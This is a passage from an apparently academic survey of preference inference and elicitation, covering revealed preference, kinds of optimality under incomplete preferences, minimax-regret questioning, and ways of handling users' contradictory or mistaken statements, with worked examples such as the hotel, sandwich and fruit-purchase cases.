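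Finding the simplest list can also be hard. A program can find in polynomial time the smallest combination size that fits the statements, but finding the smallest number of scores is NP-hard. Gilbert and colleagues use integer programming for that step.

A program can also look for simple models by leaving out whole criteria. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) selects criteria while it fits an additive value function, using a yes-or-no variable for each criterion. It calls a set of criteria *supporting* if the set can reproduce all the user's statements without the other criteria. Sales experience and human qualities form such a set for the six AGRITEC candidates above, but neither is enough alone. Assuming that Becault ignores international experience would allow more inferences about the other candidates, but nothing he said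 shows that he does.

### Purchases as statements

Economists often have only a record of what a consumer bought and at what prices, not statements of what she prefers. Each purchase implies many comparisons, because she chose one bundle of goods when she could have afforded others. Inferring preferences from such choices is called *revealed preference*. It assumes only that the consumer maximizes some utility function and always prefers more to less, so it does not require a separate value function for each good.

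Suppose she buys bundle xₜ at prices pₜ, for several purchases t. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that Crawford and De Rock (2013) place at the start of their survey of the field. It states that some utility function explains all the purchases exactly when there are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

> Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

Here Uₜ is the utility of bundle xₜ, and λₜ is the value to her of an extra euro at purchase t. Under the inequality, xₛ can be better than xₜ by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost, and it must be worse if it would have cost less. The inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, so a linear program can check whether they have a solution.

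Take a shopper who makes two purchases:

| | Price of apples per kilo | Price of pears per kilo | Apples bought | Pears bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | €1 | €1 | 8 kg | 2 kg | €10 |
| Second purchase | €2 | €1 | 3 kg | 5 kg | €11 |

The bundle (8, 2) is 8 kg of apples and 2 kg of pears. On the first occasion (3, 5) would have cost €8, less than she spent, so she prefers (8, 2) to it. On the second occasion (8, 2) would have cost €18, more than she spent, so the purchases do not contradict each other. Afriat's inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 7λ₂, and one solution is U₁ = 2, U₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

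Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to use such data to recover a consumer's preferences and forecast her demand without assuming a formula for her utility. The preferences that he recovers concern bundles she never bought as well as those she did. From the two purchases we can infer:

- (8, 2) is better than (0, 11). She could not have afforded 11 kg of pears the first time. The second time she could, for exactly €11, and chose (3, 5), which is worse than (8, 2).
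- (5.5, 3.5) is at least as good as (3, 5). It lies halfway between her two purchases, so at any prices it costs the average of what they cost. If she ever chose it, she could therefore have afforded at least one of them instead, and both are at least as good as (3, 5).

The second inference assumes that she would choose the halfway bundle at some prices. This assumption is mild because, by Afriat's theorem, if any utility function explains a set of purchases, one with this property does too.

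The purchases do not determine whether the buyer prefers (5, 3) or (3, 5). Some utility functions that satisfy Afriat's inequalities rank (5, 3) higher, and others rank it lower.

The same reasoning can predict what she will buy. Suppose she has €8 to spend when both fruits cost €1. She can afford (3, 5), so whatever she buys must be at least as good as that. Any affordable bundle with less than 3 kg of apples would have cost less than €11 on the second occasion, when she chose (3, 5), so it is worse than (3, 5). She will therefore buy at least 3 kg of apples.

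These bounds depend on transitivity. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) consider consumers who satisfy only the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out contradictions between two purchases but allows longer cycles. They show that Varian's method may reveal little about such consumers and derive other bounds that are informative.

We can infer more if we assume instead that the shopper's utility is additive, with separate value functions for apples and pears, and that each extra kilo of a fruit is worth no more to her than the one before. On the first occasion she could have exchanged her eighth kilo of apples for a third kilo of pears at no cost, and she did not, so the eighth kilo of apples is worth at least as much to her as the third kilo of pears. Her fourth and fifth kilos of apples are each worth at least as much as the eighth, and her fourth and fifth kilos of pears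 are each worth at most as much as the third. Going from (3, 5) to (5, 3) means gaining those apples and giving up those pears, so (5, 3) is at least as good as (3, 5).

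## From inferred preferences to recommendations

A traveller looking for a hotel wants one recommendation or a short list, but preference inference gives the program only a partial ranking. Under the lexicographic assumption, for example, the three hotel statements do not determine how she ranks the budget, medium and luxury hotels that are in the centre and have a pool, which are the ones she is most likely to want. When some pairs of hotels are unranked, "the best hotel" can mean several things.

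### Six meanings of "best"

Let P stand for any model that satisfies the statements Γ, and b for any alternative on offer. Two alternatives are *equivalent*, written a ≡ b, if they tie in every such P. Opt(a) is the set of models P in which a is best, alone or tied. The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "for at least one". Wilson and George compare the following notions:

| An alternative a is … | if … | In symbols |
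|---|---|---|
| necessarily optimal | it is best in every model | ∀P ∀b: a ≥ b in P |
| possibly optimal | it is best in some model | ∃P ∀b: a ≥ b in P |
| possibly strictly optimal | in some model it beats everything not equivalent to it | ∃P ∀b ≢ a: a > b in P |
| undominated | for each b not equivalent to it, it beats b in some model | ∀b ≢ a ∃P: a > b in P |
| maximally possibly optimal | no b is best in all the same models and more | no b has Opt(a) ⊊ Opt(b) |
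| extreme | some series of models narrows the choice down to it | ∃P₁, …, Pᵣ: a ∈ Bᵣ and b ≡ a for all b ∈ Bᵣ |

In the last row, B₀ contains all the alternatives, B₁ contains the best of them under P₁, B₂ contains the best members of B₁ under P₂, and so on.

The conditions for "undominated" and "possibly strictly optimal" differ only in the order of ∀ and ∃. An undominated alternative can beat each rival in a different model, while a possibly strictly optimal one must beat them all in the same model.

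A compromise can therefore be undominated without ever being best. Suppose a user ranks three alternatives by a weighted sum of two criteria, with unknown non-negative weights that add up to 1. The alternatives score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third always has a weighted sum of 4, so it beats the first when the first criterion's weight is below 0.4, and it beats the second when the second criterion's weight is below 0.4. But one of the weights is always at least ½, so one of the other two alternatives always has a weighted sum of at least 5.

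If the compromise scores (5, 5) instead, it becomes possibly optimal, because all three alternatives tie when the weights are equal. It is still not possibly strictly optimal. It becomes possibly strictly optimal if it scores (6, 6), because it then beats both others whenever the first weight is between 0.4 and 0.6.

In the hotel example, the possibly strictly optimal hotels are the three in the centre with a pool, one for each level of quality. They are also the only undominated ones. But all twelve hotels are possibly optimal, because the empty lexicographic model satisfies the three non-strict statements and ranks all hotels equally. No hotel is necessarily optimal.

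### How the sets overlap

These relations hold for any class of models that are weak orders:

- Necessarily optimal and possibly strictly optimal alternatives are all both maximally possibly optimal and extreme.
- Extreme alternatives are all both undominated and possibly optimal.
- Maximally possibly optimal alternatives are all possibly optimal.

For example, an extreme alternative is possibly optimal because it is best in the first model of its series. It is also undominated, because any alternative at least as good in every model would remain with it through every step, and the alternatives left at the end are all equivalent.

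A possibly optimal alternative can be dominated. For example, an alternative with scores (10, 0) ties with one with scores (10, 3) if the second criterion has no weight, but is worse under any other weights.

At least one alternative is always both maximally possibly optimal and extreme. There may be no necessarily optimal alternative, and there may be no possibly strictly optimal one. If any alternative is necessarily optimal, the sets of necessarily optimal, maximally possibly optimal, extreme and undominated alternatives are identical.

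Even a necessarily optimal alternative may not be possibly strictly optimal. Suppose a traveller compares hotels on a single attribute, either quality, with luxury best, or location, with the centre best, and the program does not know which. She has a choice of three hotels:

- (luxury, city)
- (luxury, not city)
- (medium, city)

The first hotel is best in both models, but it ties with the second on quality and with the third on location, so no single model ranks it above both others. It is extreme because the quality model narrows the choice to the two luxury hotels and the location model then removes the second.

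### Chaining models

The lexicographic class contains such a model, which compares options by quality first and then by location. It is the quality model followed by the location model, as defined in the lexicographic section. Wilson and George show that combining models this way makes several kinds of optimality coincide.

Their result applies to *compositional* statements. A statement is compositional if P followed by Q satisfies it whenever P and Q both do. This condition is weaker than strong compositionality, so all the statements in their language meet it. If Γ is compositional, the sets of possibly strictly optimal, extreme and maximally possibly optimal alternatives are the same. This set includes every necessarily optimal alternative, and all its members are both undominated and possibly optimal.

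The proof for extreme alternatives uses the fact that taking the best alternatives in P and then the best of those in Q gives exactly the best alternatives in the combined model, P followed by Q. A series of models that narrows the choice down to a can therefore be joined into one model. That model satisfies Γ because Γ is compositional, and only a and its equivalents are best in it.

The argument for maximally possibly optimal alternatives is longer. Let a be one of these alternatives, and let P be the chain of all models that satisfy Γ and under which a is best.

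1. Any b that is best in P ties with a in each of those models, so b is best wherever a is. Since a is maximally possibly optimal, a is also best wherever b is.
2. Now take any model Q that satisfies Γ, and consider P followed by Q. Whatever is best in this longer model is also best in P, so by step 1, everything that is best in P is best in the longer model too.
3. The best alternatives in P therefore tie in P followed by Q, which means that they also tie in Q.
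4. Since Q could be any model that satisfies Γ, these alternatives are all equivalent to a. In P, then, a beats everything that is not equivalent to it.

For weighted sums, we can similarly add a tiny multiple of the second model's weights to the first's, instead of putting one model after the other. This breaks ties without reversing any strict preference, so extreme alternatives are again possibly strictly optimal.

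Chaining does not remove the difference between undominated and possibly strictly optimal alternatives. Suppose the alternatives are (10, 0), (0, 10) and the compromise (6, 6), with higher scores better. Under lexicographic models, (10, 0) is best if the first criterion comes first and (0, 10) is best if the second does, so (6, 6) is never strictly best. A program that assumes strict priorities and shows only possibly strictly optimal alternatives will therefore leave out compromises that a user who makes trade-offs might like best.

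### Computing the sets

A program can test whether an alternative belongs to one of these sets by adding comparisons to Γ and checking consistency. For Wilson and George's language, one consistency check takes O(n²g) time, where n is the number of attributes and g is the number of statements. With m alternatives, the tests are:

| Set | Test for a | Time for each alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly optimal | Γ is consistent with all of a ≥ b together, for every other b | O(n²(g + m)) |
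| Possibly strictly optimal | Γ is consistent with all of a > b together, for every b ≢ a | O(n²(g + m)) |
| Undominated | Γ is consistent with a > b, checked separately for each b ≢ a | O(mn²g) |
| Necessarily optimal | Γ is inconsistent with b > a, checked separately for each other b | O(mn²g) |

The first two sets need one check for each alternative, while the other two may need one for each pair. With 100 alternatives, that means 100 checks for the first two sets and up to 9,900 for the others.

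The program also has to determine which alternatives are equivalent, which it can do by running the greedy algorithm from the lexicographic section once on Γ. Two alternatives are equivalent exactly when they match on every attribute in the resulting list. The best alternatives under that list are always possibly strictly optimal, so a program that has to make only one good suggestion can stop there.

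Wilson and George tested these methods on random problems with 100 to 1,000 attributes, 100 to 1,000 statements and 100 to 500 alternatives. Each attribute had two or three values. They generated ten problems for each setting and kept the statements consistent by choosing only ones that were true in a fixed lexicographic order. A quarter of the statements were fully strict, a quarter weakly strict, a quarter non-strict and a quarter negated. The results were similar for all numbers of alternatives. With 100 alternatives, the mean time to compute a whole set varied between settings as follows:

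| Set | Shortest mean time | Longest mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly optimal or possibly strictly optimal | 0.11 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
| Necessarily optimal | 0.09 seconds | 18.8 seconds |
| Undominated | 2.69 seconds | 659 seconds |

The necessarily optimal set took far less time to compute than the undominated set, although both have the same worst-case bound, probably because one failed comparison is enough to exclude an alternative and most alternatives fail early. An incremental method, which compares each alternative in turn with those kept so far, was hardly any faster than testing each alternative separately.

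In every experimental problem, the possibly optimal alternatives were the same as the possibly strictly optimal ones. In the hotel example, only three hotels are possibly strictly optimal, but the empty model makes all twelve possibly optimal. The strict statements in the experiments ruled out the empty model.

The necessarily optimal set was usually empty. When there were many statements and few attributes, it was empty less often and the other sets were smaller. The undominated set always contained the possibly optimal set, so it was never smaller, and it took much longer to compute. Wilson and George therefore suggest showing users the possibly optimal or possibly strictly optimal alternatives.

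Toffano and Wilson (2022), in *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors*, give another reason to use the possibly strictly optimal set. For important classes of models, it is the only minimal subset that can replace the full set of alternatives without loss, meaning that it contains a best alternative for every model that fits. (If several alternatives are equivalent, one of them is enough.)

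### What to ask next

If a list contains a best alternative for every model that fits, the user's choice from it is necessarily optimal. In every model that still fits after she chooses, her choice is at least as good as the rest of the list, which includes a best alternative for that model, so her choice is best in all of them. In the hotel example, the program could show her the budget, medium and luxury hotels in the centre with a pool. If she picks the luxury one, no hotel can be better for her.

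Often there are too many possibly strictly optimal alternatives to show at once, so the program has to ask about a few at a time. It should not ask about a pair whose order it can already infer, because the answer would add nothing. Even when two answers are both possible, one can help much more than the other. With numerical scores, a program can measure this by max regret, the most the user could lose by taking an alternative instead of her best one.

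The lowest max regret of any alternative is the *minimax regret*. For weights w and a set A of alternatives, it is

> minimum over a in A of the maximum over w and b of (w · b − w · a)

An alternative has a max regret of zero exactly when it is necessarily optimal. *RIGA* (2023) describes the standard procedure, which is to ask questions until the minimax regret reaches or falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, the final recommendation is necessarily optimal.

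Before that point, the alternative with the lowest max regret may never be the best one. With the scores (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the max regrets are 10, 10 and 6, so the program would recommend the compromise, (4, 4). This makes sense if the user has to accept a single recommendation and the goal is to limit her possible loss. But if the program can show her two alternatives, it should show the other two.

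### Why a good list is also a good question

The max regret of a list is the most the user could lose by having to choose from it. For the list containing (10, 0) and (0, 10), it is zero, since one of the two is always best. For a list containing (4, 4) and just one of those options, it is 6.

A list can also serve as a question, if the program asks the user which alternative on it she likes best. We can then measure the question's quality by the minimax regret that remains after the least helpful answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove that the list of k alternatives with the lowest max regret is also a best possible question with k answers, if the program looks only one question ahead. This isn't obvious, because a list of good products need not reveal much about the user's preferences.

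The proof compares the two measures in both directions:

1. Take any list whose max regret is r. Once the user has chosen from it, the alternative she chose has a max regret of at most r under the remaining weights. The minimax regret after her answer is therefore at most r.
2. Take any question that leaves a minimax regret of at most s after every answer. For each possible answer, note the alternative that the program would recommend next. Together these alternatives form a list with a max regret of at most s, because whatever her weights are, the list contains the recommendation for the answer she would give.

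By step 2, the best list's max regret is no higher than the max regret that remains after asking the best question. By step 1, using this list as a question leaves a max regret no higher than the list's own, so no question is better.

A common method that takes less computation is the *current-solution strategy*, in which the program asks the user to compare the alternative with the lowest max regret and the one that could outscore it by the most. In the example, it might ask about (4, 4) and (10, 0). If she prefers (4, 4), the first weight is at most 0.4, and (0, 10) is necessarily optimal. If she prefers (10, 0), the first weight is at least 0.4. The program should then recommend (10, 0), but she could still lose up to 2 points, because at a weight of 0.4, (10, 0) scores 4 and (0, 10) scores 6. Asking about (10, 0) and (0, 10) instead would leave no regret after either answer.

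Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five products in which the product with the lowest max regret, 0.5, is not the best under any weights. The two products in the best pair have max regrets of 0.65 and 0.75 individually, but the pair's max regret is 0.07. Any pair that includes the product with the lowest individual max regret has a max regret of at least 0.45.

Step 2 of the proof also gives a way to improve a list. The program replaces each alternative with the one it would recommend if the user chose that alternative, and repeats this until the max regret stops falling. The list never gets worse, but it may not become the best one. In the example with five products, the method turns every pair into the best pair in one step. When it starts with a list of three products, it can stop at a max regret of 0.07, although the best list of three has 0.047.

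### Finding the best list

The number of possible lists grows quickly with their length. Fifty alternatives form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Computing the max regret of each list requires solving many linear programs. *Efficient Exact Computation of Setwise Minimax Regret for Interactive Preference Elicitation* (Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson, 2021) presents a method that finds the best list without checking all of them.

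Their program builds lists one alternative at a time and records the lowest max regret found so far, r. It also stores sets of weights under which earlier lists had high regret. To improve on r, a list must contain at least one alternative for each of these sets of weights that falls short of the best total by less than r. A solver for yes-or-no conditions checks whether any list of the right size meets all these requirements and includes the alternatives already chosen. If none does, the program stops extending the current list.

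Suppose r is 1 and the program is looking for pairs among the three alternatives above. Only (10, 0) comes within 1 point of the best total when all the weight is on the first criterion, and only (0, 10) does when all the weight is on the second. A better pair must contain both, so one check rules out every pair that includes (4, 4).

For 50 undominated alternatives with four criteria, the program found the best pair in 0.19 seconds and the best triple in 0.63 seconds, on average. Checking every list with linear programs took 425 seconds for pairs and nearly two hours for triples.

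Toffano and colleagues also simulated users who started with 500 undominated alternatives and answered a series of questions about best pairs. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Answers so far | Undominated alternatives | Seconds to find the next pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 268 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 181 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 140 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 65 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 24 | 0.2 |

The first question takes the longest to compute, but it is the same for every user, so a shop could compute it in advance. Later questions are faster because each answer lets the program infer that more alternatives are dominated and discard them. Discarding them never changes the max regret of any list.

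Longer lists and more criteria remain difficult. On a database of 506 homes in Boston with 14 criteria, the program took 61 seconds to find the best pair and 182 seconds to find the best triple, but could not find the best list of four in a reasonable time. *Geometric Preference Elicitation for Minimax Regret Optimization in Uncertainty Matroids* (2025) presents a method for problems in which picking items greedily by weight gives the best result. The method asks the user to compare pairs of items and does not compute minimax regret or solve linear programs at every step.

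### What regret does not guarantee

Max regret depends on the units of the criteria, as the section on weighted sums explained, so the best question can depend on them too. Max regret also gives no limit in advance on the number of questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that the program can calculate how much regret remains after each answer, but not how many more answers it will need. A low max regret for one set of alternatives does not generally carry over to another. To reuse what it has learned for different alternatives, a program needs to estimate the weights themselves.

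Minimax regret can also make a program ask more questions than necessary. Viappiani and Boutilier note that the program may recommend the user's best option long before it can prove that nothing else is better. The user can stop as soon as she is satisfied, but the program can't calculate how far its recommendation actually falls short of her best option.

These methods assume that every answer is correct, so one mistake can rule out the user's true weights. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore also study a version in which the program assigns probabilities to the possible weights and updates them after each answer. It then looks for the list with the highest expected value to a user who chooses from it. If users always choose correctly, or make mistakes at a fixed rate, the best list to recommend is again a best question to ask. If the chance of a mistake depends on how close the alternatives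 are in value, the list may be a less useful question than the best one, but only by a limited amount.

Probabilities also make it easier to find a good list. When users choose correctly, the program can build the list one alternative at a time, always adding the one that raises the list's expected value most. A pair found this way has at least 75% of the expected value of the best pair, and a list of any length has at least 63% of the expected value of the best list of that length.

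## When the stated preferences contradict one another

If no model satisfies everything the user has said, every preference follows from her statements, along with its opposite. Suppose a program assumes that she compares alternatives lexicographically on two criteria, where higher scores are better, and she makes two statements:

1. (10, 5) > (9, 6)
2. (5, 9) > (6, 1)

If criterion 1 comes first, statement 2 fails because 5 is lower than 6. If criterion 2 comes first, statement 1 fails for the same reason. The empty model fails both because it ranks everything equal. Since no model satisfies both statements, the program would infer both that (10, 10) is better than (0, 0) and that (0, 0) is better than (10, 10).

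### Two causes

Either the user has made a mistake or the program's assumption about the form of her preferences is wrong. The two statements above make sense for someone who trades the criteria off against each other. With weights 2 and 1, the totals are 25 against 24 for statement 1 and 19 against 13 for statement 2. A program that assumes a weighted sum finds no contradiction and can infer, for example, that (10, 5) > (5, 9), because the difference (5, −4) is five times the difference in statement 1 plus one point on criterion 2.

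A preference for a over b is more likely to be a mistake if b scores at least as high on every criterion. Greco and colleagues give this as their example of a user's error. But the user may have changed her mind between statements, or she may care about something missing from the program's data.

*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives an example in which a person chooses between lotteries according to cumulative prospect theory, which allows her to treat gains and losses differently and to distort probabilities. If the program wrongly assumes expected utility, its set of candidate preference functions can exclude her true one.

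One response to a contradiction is to try a larger model class. Destercke (2026), in *Uncertainty in preference modelling*, suggests preparing a series of increasingly large classes and moving to the next whenever no model in the current one fits. However, a large enough class can also fit mistaken statements, so finding a model that fits does not prove that the user made no mistakes.

### Contradictions that go unnoticed

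Suppose the user says "at least as good as" instead of "better than" in both statements. Each order of the criteria still violates one of the statements, so only the empty model satisfies both. That is enough to pass the consistency check. The program then infers that all alternatives tie, including (10, 10) and (0, 0), and reports no error.

A program can detect the problem by checking for what Wilson and colleagues call *strong consistency*, which requires that some model fit the stated preferences and use every criterion. This check also flags a user who really does ignore a criterion, so she may need to tell the program which criteria matter to her.

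The hidden failure occurs only if the model class includes a model that ranks everything equal. When the criteria can take any scores, no weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 does this. For example, if a user states (1, 0) ≥ (0, 2) and (0, 1) ≥ (2, 0), each weight must be at least twice the other. Only zero weights would satisfy this, and they don't add up to 1, so the program detects the inconsistency.

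### Weakening strict statements

When criteria have a strict order of importance, the greedy test for consistency also locates the contradiction. Wilson and colleagues define an *inconsistency base* as a set of statements Γ′ and a set of criteria C′ that meet two conditions:

- Every criterion that supports or opposes a statement in Γ′ is in C′.
- Every criterion in C′ opposes at least one statement in Γ′.

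No model that satisfies Γ′ can use any criterion in C′. If one did, the first such criterion in its list would oppose some statement in Γ′. All the criteria that support that statement are also in C′, so none of them could come earlier in the list. The two alternatives in each statement of Γ′ therefore have to tie, so no model can satisfy Γ′ if any of its statements is strict.

Merging two inconsistency bases produces another, so there is a largest one, the *maximal inconsistency base*. It consists of the criteria that the greedy test could not add to its list and the statements that no criterion in the list supports. These meet both conditions:

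- No criterion in the list supports or opposes an unsupported statement, since the test adds a criterion only if every statement it opposes already has support.
- Every criterion outside the list opposes an unsupported statement, since otherwise the test would have added it.

No inconsistency base can be larger. The greedy list satisfies the non-strict version of every statement, so it cannot contain a criterion from any inconsistency base. The list therefore does not support the statements in such a base either.

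The user's statements are consistent exactly when the maximal inconsistency base contains no strict statement. If it contains any, Wilson and colleagues suggest replacing each with its non-strict version and drawing conclusions from the resulting set. The greedy list satisfies this weakened set. Any original statement it fails to satisfy also fails in every other model that satisfies all the non-strict versions, so no such model comes closer to satisfying the originals.

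This repair can limit the damage from a single mistake. Suppose the user choosing a SIM card says that Alpha ≥ Beta and Beta > Gamma. She then clicks the wrong button, which records that Alpha is better than a provider with the same prices for data and calls but cheaper texts. The greedy test adds calls and data but not texts, so the base contains only the mistaken statement and the price of texts. The program weakens that statement and leaves the other two unchanged. But even the weakened statement prevents any model from using the price of texts, so the program infers that she doesn't care what texts cost.

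In the example with two criteria, the greedy test cannot add anything, so the base contains both statements and both criteria. Weakening the statements gives the non-strict pair discussed above, which only the empty model satisfies. The repair removes the contradiction, but the program then wrongly infers that the user is indifferent between all alternatives, even though the user has just stated two strict preferences.

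The repair can also cancel earlier conclusions. The program infers from statement 1 alone that criterion 1 comes first and that (9, 0) > (8, 10). When the user adds statement 2, the program has to withdraw both conclusions, which is why Wilson and colleagues call these inferences *non-monotonic*.

### Removing the fewest statements

For additive value functions, Greco and colleagues look for the smallest number of statements whose removal makes the rest consistent. They give each statement a yes-or-no variable v, where 1 means that the program removes it. A strict preference a > b then becomes the constraint

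> U(a) − U(b) + Mv ≥ ε

where ε is a small positive number and M is a number somewhat larger than 1, such as 2. If v is 0, this is the usual constraint. If v is 1, it always holds, because all totals lie between 0 and 1. An integer program then minimizes the number of variables that equal 1.

Suppose Mr Becault, the chief executive choosing a sales manager, adds to his ranking of five candidates that Psorgos is better than Petron. His earlier preference for Martin over Fourny implies the opposite, so no additive value function fits. Removing either statement is enough:

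| Statement removed | Petron and Psorgos | Martin and Fourny |
|---|---|---|
| Psorgos > Petron | Petron is better | Martin is better |
| Martin > Fourny | Psorgos is better | Fourny is better |

The two repairs are equally small but give opposite answers about both pairs. A solver returns only one, and which one may depend on details of the software. To find others, Greco and colleagues add a constraint that forbids removing the same set again and re-solve the problem. They show the user all the smallest sets and let her choose. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) uses the same procedure for a group of experts, where the conflicting information can include how strongly the experts identify with one another.

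Removing a statement is a poor way to resolve a contradiction caused by a wrong assumption. In the example with two criteria, a program that keeps the lexicographic assumption can remove either statement. If it removes statement 2, criterion 1 comes first and the program infers that (9, 0) beats (8, 10). If it removes statement 1, criterion 2 comes first and the program infers that (9, 6) beats (10, 5), the opposite of what the user said. A user who gives the criteria weights of 2 and 1 would disagree with both conclusions.

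Greco and colleagues also let the user keep all her statements and accept some error. The program adds a correction to the total value of each alternative she has compared, and calculates the smallest sum of corrections that reconciles her statements. It then uses every value function whose total correction is at or slightly above this minimum. The necessary preferences can still be chained, but they no longer include all the preferences she stated.

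### Mistakes that cause no contradiction

A program that chooses its own questions may never encounter a contradiction, even if the user makes mistakes. If it asks only about pairs that it cannot yet rank, some model will fit both her earlier answers and whichever new answer she gives.

Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, give an example of choosing between four sandwiches, scored from 0 to 10. A high price score means the sandwich is cheap.

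| | Flavour | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 |
| Duck | 10 | 0 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 |

The user's true weights are 0.9 for flavour and 0.1 for price, so duck scores 9 and fish 7.6. She mistakenly says she prefers fish to duck. This answer limits the weight on flavour to ⅔, which excludes her true weight.

Under all the remaining weights, ham scores higher than duck and fish, so the program only needs to ask her to choose between cheese and ham. She correctly chooses ham, and the program calculates that ham has a max regret of zero. But she would have liked duck better by 2 points.

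The user may still notice that the recommendation looks wrong. Destercke outlines a dialogue in which the program then lists the statements that led to the recommendation and asks whether one of them was a mistake. If she corrects one, the program may reverse its recommendation.

### Weighting statements by confidence

Adam and Destercke attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each statement, and either the user or an analyst can choose it. A statement with confidence α limits the *possibility* of any model that violates it to 1 − α, rather than ruling the model out. If a model violates several statements, the simplest rule gives it the lowest of these limits. A model that satisfies every statement has possibility 1. Inconsistency is 1 minus the highest possibility of any model.

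Suppose the user has confidence 0.7 in her answer about fish and duck, and then says with confidence 0.9 that she prefers duck to ham:

| Weight on flavour | Fish over duck (0.7) | Duck over ham (0.9) | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.67 | satisfied | violated | 0.1 |
| Between 0.67 and 0.7 | violated | violated | 0.1 |
| 0.7 or more | violated | satisfied | 0.3 |

The inconsistency is 0.7, which warns the program that something is wrong. Her true weight of 0.9 is now among the most plausible.

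The program also has to keep asking about options that an earlier answer seemed to exclude. Adam and Destercke therefore calculate max regret at each level of possibility and take a weighted average. After the answer about fish and duck, cheese has the lowest average, and duck could outscore it by the most. The program therefore asks about cheese and duck next, whereas a program that took the first answer as certain would ask about cheese and ham.

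Adam and Destercke tested the method in 200 simulations with 30 random alternatives, four criteria and a weighted sum. The simulated users answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise. Each run ended at the first contradiction, after 15 questions, or when the calculated regret reached zero. The table shows how far the recommended alternative fell short of the user's best one, with all scores between 0 and 1:

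| Confidence the program gave each answer | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 1 (certain) | 0.105 |

With confidence below 1, the program sometimes detected a contradiction as early as the third question. The program stopped once it found one, so the experiment shows the benefit of caution and of noticing mistakes, but does not test a way to repair them.

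The measure of inconsistency can also reveal a wrong model class. In another simulation, the program assumed a weighted sum, but the users put most weight on each alternative's lowest score, whichever criterion it was on. Inconsistency rose clearly, though the rise took longer to appear when the users' rule was close to a plain average. These users also made random mistakes, and high inconsistency alone does not show whether the mistakes or the wrong model class caused it. *Handling inconsistency caused by a inadequate preferential model choice* then studies the effect of changing the model class partway through the questions.

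### Choosing between consistent subsets

Confidence levels can also guide a repair. Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues (2025), in *Théorie des possibilités et modèles numériques linéaires pour l'inférence*, study two ways of drawing conclusions from contradictory statements about a weighted sum. Their example has three criteria and four alternatives:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
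| Criterion 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Criterion 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The user makes three statements:

1. Criterion 1 has at least as much weight as criterion 2 (confidence 0.9).
2. Criterion 3 has at least as much weight as criterion 1 (confidence 0.8).
3. c ≥ b (confidence 0.7).

Any two of these statements are consistent, but all three together are not. The first method finds the confidence level at which the contradiction appears and ignores every statement at or below it. Here it drops statement 3 and infers a ≥ d from the other two, with confidence 0.8, the lower of their two levels. This takes polynomial time, but it can discard useful statements. If the user had made ten more statements with confidence 0.6, the method would ignore them all, even if they had nothing to do with the contradiction. Logicians call this the *drowning effect*.

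The second method accepts any conclusion that follows from some consistent subset of the statements. It avoids drowning, but it can accept both a conclusion and its opposite. Statements 1 and 2 imply a ≥ d, while statements 2 and 3 imply d > a. The program could choose the first conclusion because the least certain statement behind it has confidence 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the second. Finding a suitable subset is also harder. Gaudillier and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

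A related repair starts from a *maximal consistent subset*, a consistent set of statements that would become contradictory if the program added any of the remaining ones. There may be several such subsets. *Repair preference elicitation* (Adam and Destercke, 2022) gives an example in which four statements have two, one without the third statement and one without the fourth. The program can use confidence to choose between them.

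Destercke compared repairs for sets of 20 uncertain statements in 100 simulations. The recommended alternative fell short of the best one by 0.233 with a naive correction, by 0.130 when the program required only a given number of the statements to hold, and by 0.046 when it used the maximal consistent subset with the most certain statements. The best subset would have reduced the shortfall to 0.007, but a program cannot identify that subset without knowing the user's true preferences.

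### Giving mistakes a probability

A program can instead assume that each statement has some probability of being wrong, say 10%. For each statement, the program multiplies a model's probability by 0.9 if the model agrees with it and by 0.1 if not, then rescales the probabilities of all the models so that they add up to 1. If all models start out equally probable, the most probable ones are those that violate the fewest statements. This is similar to removing the fewest statements, except that models with more violations remain possible, with each extra violation making a model nine times less probable.

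Because no answer completely rules out a model, the program can only show that a preference is very probable. It can't guarantee, as ordinary inference does, that the preference holds in every model that fits the answers.

Adam and Destercke object that rescaling hides contradictions. In the example with two criteria, suppose the program gives each of the two possible orders a probability of ½. Each order satisfies one statement and violates the other, so each gets a factor of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After rescaling, both probabilities are ½ again, as if the user had said nothing. The program can still detect the contradiction if it records the average factor before rescaling. That average is 0.09 here, but would be 0.41 if one order satisfied both statements and the other satisfied neither.

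Destercke adds that probabilities represent ignorance badly. Suppose the program gives equal probability to six possible weights for a criterion, three below 0.5 and three above 0.55. The probability that the weight is above 0.55 is then ½. If the program adds 0.5 to the list, the probability falls to about 0.43, although the program has learned nothing about the user. Possibilities avoid this problem because every model can have possibility 1 at once. But Destercke notes that possibilities cannot express some natural judgements, such as that one conclusion is at least as probable as another.

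## How strong an assumption to make

A stronger assumption lets a program conclude more from the same statements. This table shows which of three conclusions from earlier sections follow from the three hotel statements under each of four assumptions:

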